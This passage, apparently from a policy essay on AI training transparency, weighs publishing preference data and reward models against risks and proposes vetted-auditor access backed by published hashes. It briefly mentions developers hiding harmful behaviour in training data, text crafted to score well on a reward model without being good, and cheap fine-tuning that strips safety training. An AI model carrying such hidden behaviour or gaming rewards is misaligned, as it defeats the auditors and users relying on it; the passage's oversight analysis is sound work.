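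A more serious concern is that disclosure could help people game the reward. Someone who knows which requests the safety data covers can look for those it misses, such as requests in languages it barely includes. People could also use a published reward model to write text that scores well without being good, which would matter if the developer also used it to rank answers or filter content elsewhere.

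Disclosing the preference data for a model with open weights adds limited danger. Anyone who has the weights can already remove much of the safety training through cheap fine-tuning, so they have less need to study the data. The argument against disclosure is stronger when a company uses the same data or reward model for its closed models, whose safety training outsiders can't remove. The company could then publish the data for ordinary conversations and restrict access to the safety data.

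Zingg and colleagues also object that openness can give a false sense of security. A malicious developer could hide a harmful behaviour in data that nobody has time to read in full, or publish data that it never used. They conclude that no level of openness is always best for users. Their concern applies mainly to deliberate deception. Outside researchers traced unintended side effects to Olmo's data without proof that the data was genuine, so unverified data is useful for auditing an honest developer. If the developer is dishonest, an auditor can at least test the specific claim that the model was trained on the published data by retraining on it.

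### Access for vetted auditors

A compromise is to give selected auditors access to material that the public can't see. Zingg and colleagues note that a company can let a government examine a closed model under a confidentiality agreement, though fewer people then scrutinise it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, emphasise that researchers need openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights, which is a reason to keep the restricted part small. For a commitment about training, a developer could divide the material like this:

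| Material | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Final weights, reference checkpoint, loss, β, order of stages, instructions to raters | Everyone |
| Hashes of the preference data and reward model, published before training | Everyone |
| Reward model | Vetted auditors, with scores for matched pairs available to everyone |
| Preference data and intermediate checkpoints | Vetted auditors |

Anyone could use the public material to test whether preference fine-tuning changed the model in a particular way. The vetted auditors would investigate why it changed, and rerun the preference stage if the change looked suspicious.

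The arrangement depends on how independent the auditors are. If the developer chooses and pays them, it can avoid critical ones, so a regulator or an independent body could select them instead. A confidentiality agreement can also prevent auditors from publishing the examples that would convince a reader. The agreement should therefore let them publish their test prompts, results and a general description of any problematic data without the developer's approval. The developer should also keep the material available for a second team. If the two teams disagree, the hashes will show whether they examined the same data.
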